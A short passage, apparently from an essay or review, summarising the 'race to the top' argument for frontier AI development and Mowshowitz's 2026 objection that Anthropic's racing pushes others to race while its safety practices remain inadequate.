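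He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing causes others to race too. He also thinks its safety practices are far from adequate, so he doubts that their spread makes up for the faster pace.
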